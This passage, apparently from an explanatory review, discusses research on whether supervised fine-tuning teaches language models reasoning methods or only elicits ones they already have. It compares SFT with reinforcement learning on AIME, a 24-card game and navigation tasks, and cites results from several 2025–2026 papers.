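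But the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so *s1* cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of earlier fine-tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from base models instead. It trained Qwen3 14B for the same number of steps on either 2,500 worked solutions, repeated eight times, or 20,000 solutions, each seen once. The model solved 14.7% of the AIME problems before training, 61.7% after training on the repeated solutions and 48.0% after training on the 20,000 seen once. Repetition thus helped more than variety, although 20,000 solutions repeated eight times, in larger batches, gave 66.0%.

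### When the rules change

If SFT teaches a method, the model should be able to use it when the task changes slightly. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this with a card game where the player must make 24 from four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a king, a queen and two twos, for example, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 works under the training rule, but the new rule requires a different solution, such as 13 + 12 − 2/2.

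The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning on answers that a program checked. The table shows success under the changed rules.

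| Task | After initial SFT | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

More SFT nearly destroyed the model's ability to navigate with "left" and "right". The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller and depended partly on letting the model try again after a failed check. In the text version of the card game, training raised the score by about 6 points with ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 with one. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed without some SFT first, because the base model's rambling answers could not earn rewards.

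The fixed rule in the training data probably contributed to SFT's failure. If a king counts as 10 in every demonstration, the model can reproduce the answers without reading the rule, much as Goyal's models could ignore a passage that repeated facts they had already learned. But reinforcement learning used the same fixed rule, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Several later papers dispute the general claim in Chu's title. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, with suitable data, ordinary SFT can match or exceed reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a result in which SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning when trained on demonstrations with written reasoning and varied prompts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT falls behind on unfamiliar problems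 when its demonstrations cover too few solution methods, and that a better mixture closes the gap with no more examples than reinforcement learning uses.

Ren and colleagues add that researchers may stop training too early. In their experiments, scores on subjects outside the training data often fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. They also trained models on worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like Chu's. Qwen3 14B improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 37.5% to 43.8% on a coding test, although the game contains no science or programming. Training on varied mathematics problems with only short solutions helped less, raising these scores to 48.3% and 40.3%. The model presumably carried over a way of working from the game, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

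### Teaching a method or prompting one

These gains could mean that SFT taught the models a way of reasoning, or that it prompted them to use one they already had. The survey cites evidence for both. In one study, training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, though such examples are very unlikely to have taught a sound method. In another, models trained on simple skills with the steps written out combined those skills to solve unfamiliar, more complex problems.

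The Countdown experiment also fits either reading. The same demonstrations raised Qwen3 14B's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, but InternLM2.5 20B's only from 1.7% to 2.3%. The stronger model may already have had the method, or it may have learned it more easily. Raghavendra's curves are similarly ambiguous.

The evidence is clearer for questions that a model answers without writing out steps. Training can teach a model to join facts in these answers, but the skill extends only to facts that it has already used as a second step. With written steps, the models also joined facts about invented couples that they had never joined before. When Balesni and colleagues removed the worked two-step examples from training, Llama 3 still learned the separate facts, but its accuracy with written steps fell sharply. However, Llama 3 had already been instruction-tuned and could presumably write out steps,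 so the examples may only have kept it from answering too quickly.

An experimenter could separate the two readings by controlling what the model sees in pretraining. Suppose two copies of a network learn the same single facts, but only one is also trained on worked examples that join them. Both then get the same SFT on a few hundred worked questions and are tested on joining kinds of facts that neither has seen joined, such as the birthplace of a person's employer. If both copies do equally well, SFT can teach the method. If only the copy pretrained on worked examples succeeds, SFT depends on a method learned in pretraining. If the other copy catches up only after many thousands of demonstrations, SFT can teach the method but needs far more data than it does to bring out a method the model already has.
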